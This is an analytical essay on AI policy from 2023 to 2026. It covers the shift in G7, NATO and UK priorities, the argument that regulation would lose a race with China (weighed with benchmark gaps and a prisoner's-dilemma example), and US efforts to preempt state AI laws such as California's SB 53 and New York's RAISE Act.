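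In 2025 the leaders worried mainly about electricity grids and people and businesses missing out on AI. They did not mention AI-assisted fraud or biological threats, and they attached a plan to help small firms adopt AI.

Kraus describes this history as a full circle. The 2025 statement is a sharp turn from 2023 but would have looked fairly normal in 2017. The shock of ChatGPT may have made governments unusually cautious for about two years, in which case some of the later change was that shock wearing off.

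NATO's documents shifted in the same direction, though less clearly. The alliance began work on a certification standard for responsible AI in 2023, and its revised AI strategy of 2024 had a section on misuse. But in the same month as the revised strategy, four months before the American election, NATO also planned to adopt new technologies faster. In the summary it published in 2025, NATO calls for putting them to use within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepts some "acquisition and procedural risks" in order to "win the technology adoption race". These are risks in how armies buy equipment, not risks from AI.

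Kraus's third case is the Munich Security Conference, where AI companies announced a voluntary accord in 2024 against deceptive AI content in elections. The accord expired at the end of that year, and nobody offered a replacement in 2025. This is weaker evidence because the companies had written the accord for a year with unusually many elections.

Counting words is a reasonable way to compare documents of the same kind from the same body. It shows what the signatories were willing to emphasise together. But a G7 statement needs every leader's agreement, so a single government can keep a word out, and its absence from the 2025 statement does not show that all seven had lost interest. A document can also use a word without committing to much. The Paris statement contains "safety" four times, once in the Bletchley summit's name, and commits nobody to testing a model. Kraus avoids the worst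 of these problems by checking which dangers and actions the documents cover. Even so, none of the three bodies repealed a binding rule, so these are changes of emphasis.

### Why Kraus puts Trump first

Kraus puts the Trump administration first mainly because of American influence. Biden's officials had led much of the diplomacy on AI. They introduced the first major UN General Assembly resolution on the subject and reached an understanding with China on limiting AI in decisions about nuclear weapons. When Trump's officials lost interest, this diplomacy no longer had its most powerful sponsor. Trump was also imposing tariffs and had twice paused military support for Ukraine, so allied leaders had good reason to avoid another argument with him.

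Kraus also attributes the change to AI's growing record of success. OpenAI said its yearly revenue had passed $10 billion, and Ukraine was using AI in drone warfare. In Ipsos polls, public optimism about the benefits of AI products also rose between 2022 and 2024, by 10% in France and Germany and by 4% in the United States.

Kraus's account of American influence is plausible, but the evidence for ranking it first among the causes is mostly timing and the importance of the United States. Trump's return, DeepSeek's R1 and a surge of investment all came within a few weeks, so timing alone can't separate their effects. Events in particular countries are a better test.

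### Work that continued

Cooperation on safety continued below the level of presidents and prime ministers. Bengio's team published the first full International AI Safety Report just before the Paris summit, where the signatories repeated their support for a UN scientific panel on AI. Several AI safety institutes jointly tested models for threats, and the British and Canadian institutes signed an agreement to cooperate. Britain and China held their first official dialogue on AI, and researchers meeting in Singapore agreed on priorities for safety research.

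Kraus thought such examples were "increasingly the exception". Ó hÉigeartaigh was more hopeful, suggesting that safety work might do better away from the big summits, in a narrower process for the most advanced models that would seem less threatening to Washington. Fuelle and Lang (2025), in *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*, argued that governments keen on adoption should want testing anyway, because businesses won't rely on systems they don't trust. Such technical cooperation is valuable, but it mostly produces knowledge, and in 2025 the governments at these meetings made little progress towards obliging companies to act on it.

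### Britain's delayed bill and renamed institute

The United Kingdom is the most useful case because its change of government should have led to more regulation. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 and promised in its first legislative programme to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" on AI, according to *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* by Deniston, Edwards and Bond. The planned bill would have required companies to submit large language models to the UK's AI safety institute for testing.

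The UK government's delay of its AI bill counts as a reversal. Ministers expected to publish the bill before Christmas 2024, but put it off until at least the summer, and then until the next session of Parliament. When that session opened on 13 May 2026, the government's programme contained no separate AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*).

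The government's official reason for the delay was that it wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* cites anonymous Labour sources who said ministers were afraid of discouraging investment, particularly by American technology firms. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* cites The Guardian for a stronger claim, also from anonymous Labour sources, that ministers were trying to please the Trump administration. The two outlets may well have relied on the same few people, so their reports shouldn't count as independent confirmation. A comment from Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* adds that the government hoped to avoid tariffs.

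These motives are hard to separate, because the investors Britain wanted were mostly American. The government had already published a plan for growth through AI in January 2025, and it missed its first deadline for the bill between Trump's election and his inauguration. The hope of investment therefore probably slowed the bill at first, and American pressure made reviving it less attractive.

Three days after the Paris summit, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech, and it gained a team on criminal misuse, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute's work "won't change". This was not quite true, since Britain had promised in 2023 that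 the institute would study bias and misinformation, as Kraus notes. The same press release announced a partnership with Anthropic to use AI in public services.

Explaining the institute's new name in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that Britain must not ignore them. He also told the institute to test models wherever they came from, open or closed. His explanation does not support Fuelle and Lang's view that the new name marked a move away from existential risk. When Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute four months later, he did not mention risks from the models themselves. The British renaming was therefore the milder of the two, and the delay to the bill mattered much more, because the bill would have made testing compulsory.

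By the autumn of 2026, Britain had partly changed direction again under a new Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that in October the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This is close to the main idea of the shelved AI bill. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI, a principle he wanted other countries to adopt (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Two days later, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that Britain would seek international agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027 before passing its own AI law.

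*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that ministers had not decided how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover. Still, Trump was in office throughout, so American pressure had not permanently ruled out British testing powers. A new prime minister and much more capable models could each help explain the change, but they arrived too close together to separate their effects.

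### Japan, South Korea and Canada

| Country | Main steps | Had the government changed? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Delayed its AI bill; renamed its institute | Yes, to a party that had promised regulation | Hope of investment, then US pressure |
| Japan | Passed a law in 2025 to promote AI research and use | New prime minister in October 2024, same party | Fear of falling behind, and an older preference for voluntary rules |
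| South Korea | Passed a general AI law in December 2024 | Not yet; the opposition won the presidency in June 2025 | Fear of falling behind |
| Canada | Lost its proposed AI law in January 2025; hosted the G7 that June | New prime minister in March 2025, same party | Domestic politics for the law; US pressure is plausible for the G7 statement |

Japan and South Korea had no general AI laws before, so their new laws did not withdraw any protection, though both countries are often listed among those that retreated. Commentators quoted by Kraus called South Korea's law "far more innovation-friendly" than the EU's AI Act, but it was still a new law on AI, and neither the US Congress nor the UK Parliament passed one. Japan had led the G7 to a voluntary code in 2023, when concern about safety was at its height, so its new law, which mainly promotes AI, is not much of a departure.

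Canada's bill to regulate high-impact AI systems died when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament two weeks before Trump's inauguration, during a crisis over Trudeau's leadership. American pressure did not kill the bill, but it better explains the G7 statement, because Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, needed a text that Trump would accept at a time when Trump was talking about annexing Canada. Carney may also have preferred to talk about growth.

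All three countries signed the Paris statement that the United States had refused to sign, so they were not simply following Washington. However, signing required little of them because the statement contained no binding duties.

Fear of falling behind applies to all four countries, though the evidence is circumstantial. Kraus cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power and China 15%, which left about 10% for everyone else. A government in that position may feel that it can't risk a rule that sends investors elsewhere. But a country that imports most of its AI has more reason to test it, which the clause proposed in London in October 2026 would allow.

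## The argument that regulation would lose the race with China

The main American argument against AI regulation also comes from a fear of falling behind, although the United States is ahead. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" in 2025, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice": a government gives up safety rules in order to win and plans to deal with the consequences afterwards. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, thinks the argument fails, but sets out what it has to assume. Other critics dispute a further assumption, about China's aims. Together, the premises are:

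1. China is racing for the same goal as the United States, which in the strongest version is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.
2. A lead would last long enough to matter.
3. Safety rules would slow American companies enough to endanger the lead.
4. The security gained by leading outweighs the added risk of moving faster with fewer rules.

If all four claims are true, the United States should loosen or postpone its safety rules. The last three are matters of degree, so the argument can hold for one rule but not another. For example, a rule that delays a company by a week needs much less justification than one that delays it by a year.

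### Is China racing for the same goal?

China's leaders want their country to lead in AI. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to take "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he urged the Politburo to master advanced chips and basic software. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the *People's Daily* that AI was the "strategic commanding height" in competition between major powers.

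A country can want all this without trying to build superintelligence before anyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds little public sign that China is trying to do so, and notes that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race. *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the safety researcher who wrote about the Paris summit for RUSI, goes further. It concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the politicians they lobby and have a commercial interest in policies that favour competition.

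There are good replies to this. Chinese policy debates are mostly secret, so public statements are weak evidence of what the government intends. Companies may also have aims that their government does not share. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites a report that the head of Alibaba had made artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most human intellectual work, the company's main objective. If ordinary commercial research leads to superintelligence, China could also reach it without aiming to.

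Americans could also make the premise true by acting on it. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended trying to reach AGI first through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if it believes the United States is racing.

China has made its own proposals for international rules. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and at the Bletchley summit two weeks later its representative, Wu Zhaohui, said that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI. Abiri describes the initiative as supporting general principles while refusing anything that might contain China's progress. More recently, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned of AI-generated political rumours and easier hacking, and named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as examples,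 according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). These worries are real, but they are largely about threats to the Communist Party's control and to China's computer networks, and they don't show that Beijing would limit its own most powerful models.

An enforceable agreement would make China's aims less important, but Chatham House considers one politically impossible at present. Inspectors would need access to confidential model weights and training processes, which China cannot accept, and the United States has little reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. The evidence for a Chinese race to superintelligence is weak, but without such an agreement, an American government that slowed down could not be sure that China would do the same.

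### How long would a lead last?

The best case for a lasting lead depends on AI doing AI research. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, human researchers no longer limit the pace, and each improvement speeds up the next. Amadori and colleagues call the belief that the first country to reach this point could dominate all others the "dominance doctrine". On this view, a six-month lead can become decisive without getting longer, because six months of progress that once meant a slightly better chatbot later means the difference between human-level and superhuman AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* are a well-known case for racing, thought that in those conditions "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Even Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that such a threshold is plausible.

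The United States also has more computing power and money than China. Abiri puts its AI computing capacity in 2025 at about ten times China's, while the Epoch AI estimate that Kraus cites implies five times. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. But comparing private investment is misleading because the Chinese state pays for so much, and Chatham House puts China's total AI investment at $98 billion for 2025.

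Despite these advantages, Chinese models have stayed close. Abiri relies on Stanford's AI Index for 2025, which compared the best models from each country on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Later measurements use other tests. Caixin Global (2026) reported on the next AI Index, ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) covered research by Bloomberg Intelligence, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure for the autumn. Epoch AI and the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), measured the gap in months.

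| Source | Comparison | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Abiri | Chatbot Arena, January 2024 | 9.3% |
| Abiri | Chatbot Arena, February 2025 | 1.7% |
| Caixin Global | Stanford's AI Index for 2026 | 2.7% |
| ChinaTechNews | Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | 6%, after averaging 10–15% over the previous year |
| China Daily | Best models, October 2026 | About 3% |
| Epoch AI | All leading models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
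| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, June 2026 | About 6 months |

The percentages come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap closed in early 2025, reopened and closed again. They can also make a large difference look small. On PhD-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a software test that CAISI had kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On hacking problems, V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

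CAISI combined its results into a single score for each model, 800 for V4 Pro and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. Each 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was only about two months behind the leading American models. CAISI's estimate of eight months is more reliable, even though CAISI has an interest in the result because it is run by the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the scores, and when it repeated one of DeepSeek's tests it got the same result.

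Lags in months are also hard to measure because companies release new models at irregular intervals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that the answer depends on whether a Chinese model is matched with the next American model above it or the next one below. A better method is to draw a smooth trend through each country's best models and compare the trends, as CAISI does.

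Judging the race by a single model can be misleading, as the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows. The model, from the Beijing company Moonshot, beat the best American ones at one kind of programming, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described a race reset overnight. K3 was third in the world in one general ranking that month, but by mid-September newer American models had pushed it down to ninth, as ABC News reported. The American lead may also be larger than these figures suggest, since CAISI compares only publicly released models.

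Abiri concludes that an advantage in AI lasts only months, which is right about any particular ability. The price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in about two years, researchers change jobs and publish their methods, and hackers stole details of OpenAI's technology in 2023. But Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to 2025 was American. The United States has kept its lead by developing new abilities before China matched the existing ones, and Abiri's figures for early 2025 make that lead look more fragile than it turned out to be.

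Nobody knows whether a lead of six or eight months would be enough, because that depends on how close AI is to improving itself. Some predictions of a decisive lead have already failed. Anthropic told investors, in a pitch quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. But in the summer of 2026, a Chinese company with far fewer chips had the third-best model in the world. Still, AI now does a large part of the programming in AI research, so the prediction may have been too early rather than simply wrong.

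The closer China is, the more easily a delay could make the United States lose its lead, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, made this argument. But if China is always a few months behind, the lead gives the United States only a few months of exclusive use of each new ability. The argument that regulation is too dangerous because the race is close therefore depends on something like Aschenbrenner's threshold, after which the loser can't catch up.

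### How much would safety rules slow American companies?

Regulation would certainly slow companies somewhat. They would have to pay people to write reports and run tests, and small companies would feel the cost most. If the American lead is about eight months, a compulsory three-month review would use up more than a third of it.

The best evidence of such a delay comes from China. The search company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators completed a security assessment, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh's account in Abiri's article. China has regulated algorithms that recommend content since March 2022. Its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force. The Chinese rules require companies to register their algorithms, pass security assessments and keep their models' answers in line with "core socialist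 values". Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated text, images, sound and video.

Chinese regulators approved more than 40 models in the six months to January 2024, and companies had registered 346 generative AI services by March 2025. Under these approval and registration requirements, and with fewer chips than their American competitors, Chinese developers stayed within months of the frontier. This makes it hard to believe that every safety rule would make the United States lose the race.

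The success of Chinese companies under regulation doesn't show that rules don't hold companies back, since they might have done better without them. The Chinese rules also differ from most American proposals. They apply to services offered to the public, so a company can train and test a powerful model before it has to satisfy the censors. California's SB 1047 would have applied before training began. Much of China's regulatory effort also goes into political control, which may delay a chatbot's release without making it less useful to someone building a weapon.

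Scholars disagree about how strictly China regulates AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the 2023 rules "quite heavy-handed". Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, thinks China is deliberately lenient towards its AI companies and that this may give them a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Before adopting the rules, regulators did drop requirements that every service be licensed and that models produce only true and accurate answers. Both scholars may be right if China is strict about politics and lenient about most other things. Zhang's view better supports the American argument, because it implies that a government can help its companies by regulating them less.

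Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation speeds up innovation. The evidence is mostly about other industries:

- After Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees and set deadlines for its reviews, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. This shows that a regulator can become faster. But 9.9 months is longer than the whole American lead in AI.
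- British financial companies that tested products under a regulator's supervision got permission to sell them 40% sooner than companies using the standard procedure. The comparison is between a lighter form of regulation and a heavier one, so it does not tell us how regulated companies compare with unregulated ones.
- In a survey, 57% of institutional investors said that clear rules would do most to help the market grow. Abiri presents this as early evidence about AI regulation, but the investors were talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

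Anu Bradford, whose work Abiri also uses, argues that Europe fell behind in technology mainly because of its fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. If so, copying some of Europe's digital rules would not put the United States in Europe's position. This weakens Cruz's warning about "European-style regulations", though it does not measure the cost of any particular AI rule.

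Proposed rules differed greatly in how much they would have slowed American companies. Biden's order would have made companies report tests and security measures that the leading ones mostly had already, which might have taken some staff time but caused hardly any delay. SB 1047's safety plans and yearly audits would have been a greater burden. The halt of at least six months proposed in the 2023 open letter would have used up most of the American lead if Chinese companies had carried on. The premise that regulation would cause a serious delay is therefore true of the halt, doubtful for SB 1047 and very hard to believe for the reporting requirement.

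Some rules would help the United States stay ahead of China. A rival that steals a model's weights gets the trained model without paying to train it, so someone who cares mainly about beating China should want companies to protect their weights. Biden's executive order had asked companies to report how they did this.

### Is the added security worth the added risk?

People have long believed that a country is safer when it is much stronger than its rival. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski argued that a far stronger country does not need to fight for what it wants, while a weaker one would be foolish to fight. Aschenbrenner gives a reason for wanting a large lead that should appeal more to people worried about AI. He argues that a country with a comfortable lead could slow down at the most dangerous moment to make sure that its AI does what people intend, while a country only just ahead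 could not slow down without risking its lead.

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in racing. The United States might lose. The race might cause a war, perhaps over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, or perhaps because one country attacks the other's data centres to avoid falling hopelessly behind. And developers in a hurry might lose control of a superintelligent system, in which case neither country would win.

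They also doubt that anyone would use the lead as Aschenbrenner hopes. His plan requires leaders who care enough about safety to slow down while a rival is catching up. In their view, the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control. A government that has cut its safety rules to build a lead would have to bring in stricter ones just when speed seemed most valuable.

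An example with made-up figures shows how the gains and risks fit together. Suppose two countries each value winning at 10 and a disaster, such as losing control of an AI system, at −100. A country that cuts its safety rules raises its own chance of winning by 10 percentage points and lowers the other's by the same amount. It also raises the risk of disaster for both by half a percentage point.

If one country cuts its rules, its better chance of winning is worth 0.10 × 10 = 1, and the added risk of disaster subtracts 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, so it gains 0.5 overall. The other country loses 1 from its worse chance of winning and 0.5 from the added risk. If both cut their rules, their chances of winning return to where they started, but the risk of disaster rises by one percentage point, so each loses 1.

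| | China keeps its rules | China cuts its rules |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps its rules** | US 0, China 0 | US −1.5, China +0.5 |
| **US cuts its rules** | US +0.5, China −1.5 | US −1, China −1 |

Whatever China does, the United States comes out 0.5 better by cutting its rules, and the same is true for China. Both therefore cut their rules, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is close to what Abiri means by "mutually assured deregulation". Cruz could accept every number in the table and still conclude that the United States should cut its rules, unless there were some way to hold China to an agreement.

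The result depends, however, on how much risk is added and, just as much, on the size of the delay. If cutting the rules adds two percentage points of risk instead of half a point, the loss is 2 and the gain is 1, so even a country that cuts them alone is worse off. The break-even point is one point of added risk. If the rules were so light that cutting them raised the chance of winning by only two points, the gain would be 0.2, and a country would do better to keep them whatever its rival did.

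How much risk people will accept depends most on how bad they think losing would be. Someone who believes that a Chinese victory would mean permanent tyranny might value winning at 100 instead of 10, and would then accept up to ten percentage points of added risk. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compared this sort of reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and feared it could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

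In the example, the risk of disaster is the same whoever wins. But if American companies are more careful than Chinese ones, an American victory would make disaster less likely, which is a reason to race. This is probably the best reply to the charge of recklessness, though each safety rule the United States removes weakens it.

The example also leaves out safety measures that don't reduce either side's chance of winning. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have been bad for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues think governments could share methods for controlling AI for the same reason, even without a treaty.

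The argument is strong against a long halt that only Americans observe, but weak against light reporting, testing and security requirements, which made up most of what the United States had adopted or seriously considered. It is hardest to judge for rules like SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, because both the delay and the reduction in risk could be large and nobody has measured either.

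### Did the argument change policy?

Whether the argument is right doesn't settle whether it changed policy, because governments can act on bad arguments and use good ones to justify what they already wanted to do. Abiri calls the Regulation Sacrifice a dominant way of thinking about policy and supports this with quotations from Cruz, Vance, Sacks, OpenAI and Google. The quotations show that powerful people used the argument in public, but not that any of them would have supported regulation without it.

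Many people who believed the United States was in a race with China wanted more rules, so that belief alone was not enough to produce deregulation. In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden said that America, not China, must lead in AI, and also called for safeguards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Senate in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries, but he also warned that AI could pose grave threats to national security within two or three years. Abiri notes that Democrats generally thought well-designed rules would help the United States lead, while Republicans feared that regulation would go too far.

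The Trump administration did not always act as if it were in a desperate race either. It loosened chip controls several times and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington was not really racing. Officials could answer that Chinese companies would otherwise buy Chinese chips, and they had made a similar argument about other countries when they dropped Biden's diffusion rule. But a government that thinks the race is important enough to justify a greater risk of disaster should be very reluctant to sell its rival advanced chips, which are the main thing the rival lacks.

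Some federal oversight of AI was returning by the summer of 2026, with Trump's June order on AI and security, even though the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed. The gap was the smallest yet on Bloomberg Intelligence's measure, and *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American policy as being at a crossroads. If fear of losing to China had been driving deregulation, the United States should have deregulated faster as the gap narrowed. The return of some oversight does not prove that competition with China had no effect, since more capable models may have frightened officials for other reasons, but it does show that a closer race does not always lead to fewer rules.

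The argument probably did more to prevent new rules than to remove old ones. Trump did not mention China when he promised to revoke Biden's order, but Chatham House reports that people often answer calls to slow AI development by pointing to the race. It also blames competition between the two countries for stalling talks on global AI governance. In Congress, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that the United States would lose to China without it, and the House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025.

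## The attempts to block state AI laws

The House's ten-year ban was the first of several attempts to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws. The Senate removed it in July 2025, Republican leaders failed to revive it that autumn, and Trump then tried to do the same through an executive order. By late November 2026, Congress had not passed a ban, and the administration had not won a court ruling against a state AI law.

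### Why an executive order cannot override a state law

Preemption means federal law overriding state law on the same subject. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can block state AI laws by passing an act that says so. Courts can also find preemption without an explicit clause if a company could not obey both laws, if the state law defeats the purpose of the federal one, or if Congress has regulated a subject so fully that it left no room for state law. Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but only with powers Congress gave them. All of these require an act of Congress, and there was no general federal law on AI for a state law to conflict with.

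Two Supreme Court cases about California's pork laws show the difference a federal statute makes. In 2012 the Court struck down the state's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Congress had barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, and the Court found that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" (quoted in Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). In 2023 the Court upheld a ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of California's pork came from other states. The producers had no federal statute to rely on in that case, and instead argued unsuccessfully that California was burdening trade between the states.

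An executive order is only an instruction to federal agencies. A president can use one to have government lawyers challenge a state law in court, or to withhold federal money from states when Congress has given officials that discretion. The state law stays in force unless a judge strikes it down or the state repeals or amends it.

### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

House Republicans put the ban, usually called the moratorium, into Trump's large tax and spending bill. It would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, except laws that treated AI like any other technology. Because there was no federal standard to take their place, the moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with what Bullock calls "essentially nothing".

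The House passed the bill 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill if she had, which would have defeated it.

The ban was part of a budget bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need, but only if its provisions have a real effect on federal spending or revenue. A ban on state laws has no obvious effect on either, so Ted Cruz rewrote it as a condition on money from BEAD, a $42 billion programme to extend broadband internet. He later narrowed the condition to a new $500 million, so that a state could in principle keep its AI laws and forgo the extra money. Opponents feared that the wording still put a state's existing broadband grant at risk.

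Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, then negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It shortened the moratorium to five years and made exceptions for laws on children's safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. The second exception mattered in Tennessee, which has a large music industry and had passed a law in 2024 against AI imitations of singers. But laws covered by either exception would have lost that protection if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day and proposed removing the whole provision. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

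The size of the vote overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once he saw he would lose. The vote does show that Republican leaders could not find 50 votes for even the softened version. They had 53 senators, so if every Democrat was opposed, four Republicans were enough to defeat it.

### What California and New York passed

States kept passing AI laws after the vote. On 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Scott Wiener. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their model weights and handle dangers from models used inside the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that a single incident will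 kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control that injures someone. They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. The law protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

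Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's similar RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's executive order against state AI laws. She and legislators had agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed a third law of this kind in 2026, which also requires audits by outside firms.

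These laws restored part of Biden's order, which Trump had revoked. The order required developers to report their safety tests to the federal government, whereas the state laws require them to publish how they manage risk. SB 53 applies to nearly all the leading American laboratories because most of them are in California.

None of the three laws bans releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, as SB 1047 would have. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most ambitious had failed, while modest ones that followed industry practice had become law. Companies can also comply without revealing much. Bullock notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a bare-bones framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one. For a company at the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is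 0.2% of annual revenue.

### The defence bill and the December 2025 order

Republicans in Congress tried again to block state AI laws in November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump called for a single federal standard, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, which makes it useful for passing measures that might fail alone. But the bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans needed some Democratic votes. Republican leaders gave up on adding preemption to the bill in early December.

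Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. In the official text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he gave officials several tasks:

- The attorney general was to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws. States that had them would lose access to BEAD money left over after the cost of building networks.
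- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deceiving consumers.
- White House advisers were to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI laws, though not those protecting children.

A Justice Department memo setting up the task force in January repeated the order's main argument that "50 different regulatory regimes" make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups.

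Alan Butler, head of the civil-liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), answered that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, had made the same legal point days before Trump signed.

They were right about the law, but an order can discourage legislators without overriding state law. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* reports that the threat to broadband money influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills, even though the Commerce Department had missed its deadline for naming the state laws it considered onerous. Uncertainty about which laws would cost a state money may have made the threat more effective. The threat did not work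 everywhere, since the number of state AI bills kept rising, and in June the Associated Press's *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026) found both parties still passing them.

### Colorado's law and the courts

The order singled out Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by high-risk AI systems. In Trump's view, the law might force a model to give false answers to avoid unequal results for protected groups. In April 2026, xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Harmeet Dhillon, the assistant attorney general for civil rights, said states could not make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

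One of the Justice Department's legal arguments was against the Colorado law's exemption for AI systems used to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains that the department argued the exemption allowed people to be treated differently because of race or sex without the justification the Constitution requires. Colorado could have answered this argument by deleting the exemption, but the department's other objections to the law would have remained. The argument would also be little use against SB 53, which has nothing to do with discrimination.

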